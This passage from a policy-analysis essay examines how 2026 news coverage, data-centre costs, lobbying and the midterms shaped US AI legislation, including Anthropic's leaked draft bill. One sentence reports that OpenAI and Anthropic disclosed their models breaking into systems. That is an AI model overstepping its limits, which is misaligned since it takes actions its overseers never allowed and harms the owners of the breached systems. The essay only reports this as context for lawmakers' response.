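This is the clearest case in 2026 of coverage affecting AI policy, because Anthropic's response addressed the particular clause that the reporting had exposed. The effect was small, since Anthropic promised only to change the wording on state laws in a proposal and did not promise to change the requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe in court. A reporter should get the revised draft and compare it with the original to see whether the new clause leaves more state laws in force or only describes the same override more clearly.

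Politico's report needed far less to go right than Coxon's warning did. The report gave a few critics a document to examine, and the company that had to respond could change the text itself. Coxon's warning had to change how millions of people ranked the issue, because nobody in its enormous audience could change the relevant text directly.

### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) says in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI had become a prominent issue, with candidates in both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside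 some local races and ballot measures.

The two readings are compatible, because candidates can talk about AI a great deal while most people vote on something else. A journalist who quoted only WilmerHale might describe the election as being about AI, while one who quoted only Transformer's judgement about votes might miss how much the campaigns had changed. The subjects WilmerHale lists are mostly immediate harms and costs, so they give little reason to think that fear of extinction decided the election.

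Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. This is weak evidence that the groups changed the results. A group that supports 20 candidates who were already going to win can report 20 victories without changing any votes, and an election that favoured one party would improve the record of any group that mostly backed that party's candidates. A better test would be whether the candidates each group supported did better than earlier elections and polls suggested they would.

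Both publications have interests to disclose. A law firm can sell advice to companies that fear subpoenas. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, whose largest funder is concerned about catastrophic risk. Transformer said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Other reasons politicians acted

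Data centres probably prompted more politicians to act than warnings of extinction did. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centres in the summer of 2026. That was before Coxon's post. Johnson's choice of a data-centre bill for the House's last days before the election also suggests that data centres were the stronger motive. Families see their electricity bills whether or not a newspaper covers the subject, so coverage of AI can't explain all of this response.

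Real incidents gave politicians another reason to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins about a week apart that summer (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). But the rush of statements in Congress came in the days after the researcher's post rather than right after the incidents, so the coverage probably determined when members spoke. Most members also learned of the incidents through the news, which makes the effect of the incidents hard to separate from that of the coverage.

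Lobbying is harder to observe than coverage because much of it happens in private. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) based its account of the Senate talks on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, so at least one lobbyist knew what the senators were considering before the public did. A researcher could try to separate the influence of lobbying from that of coverage by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the dates of meetings and major stories. Congress doesn't publish most drafts, so this would depend on leaks or cooperative staff.

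### Whether alarm produces worse laws than silence

Some critics of alarming coverage expect frightened politicians to pass careless laws, and the Sanders–Casar bill shows why. According to Cappelletti, the bill would ban any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, so a court would need to know which abilities count and who measures them. Sponsors can settle such questions while drafting a bill, but they may have less time if the public expects immediate action.

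Other critics expect alarm to help the largest developers, which can offer Congress a ready-made bill and can afford to comply with complicated rules. In *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Stan (2026) reports that Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic's draft partly supports this view, because it proposed limits on the government's power to respond to a danger the company had warned Congress about.

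But proposals to override state laws predate the September alarm. The bipartisan June draft would have overridden them for three years, and Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of a single federal law have a serious argument. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A small developer may find 50 sets of rules harder to follow than OpenAI would. Whether the public gains depends on what replaces the state laws, because a weak federal law could remove an audit requirement without replacing it.

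The opposite fear is that without coverage, lobbyists will write the rules unopposed. The leaked bill supports this fear better than the September warnings support the fear of panic. Anthropic promised to change its draft after the public saw it, while the September alarm had produced no federal law by the election. Still, one leak is little evidence, and the alarm may have created the opening for Anthropic's bill, in which case both fears would be partly right.

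Coverage is most useful while lawmakers are still drafting. Most outlets reported the warnings, which took no legal knowledge to explain. Fewer readers probably learned what "duty of care" meant in the Senate talks, though it could affect every frontier developer. According to Reuters, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A reporter could ask what counts as reasonable, what happens if a company refuses, and which state laws would no longer apply. Reporters could have told readers a good deal about Anthropic's draft in one sentence: "The government could block a dangerous AI model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent."
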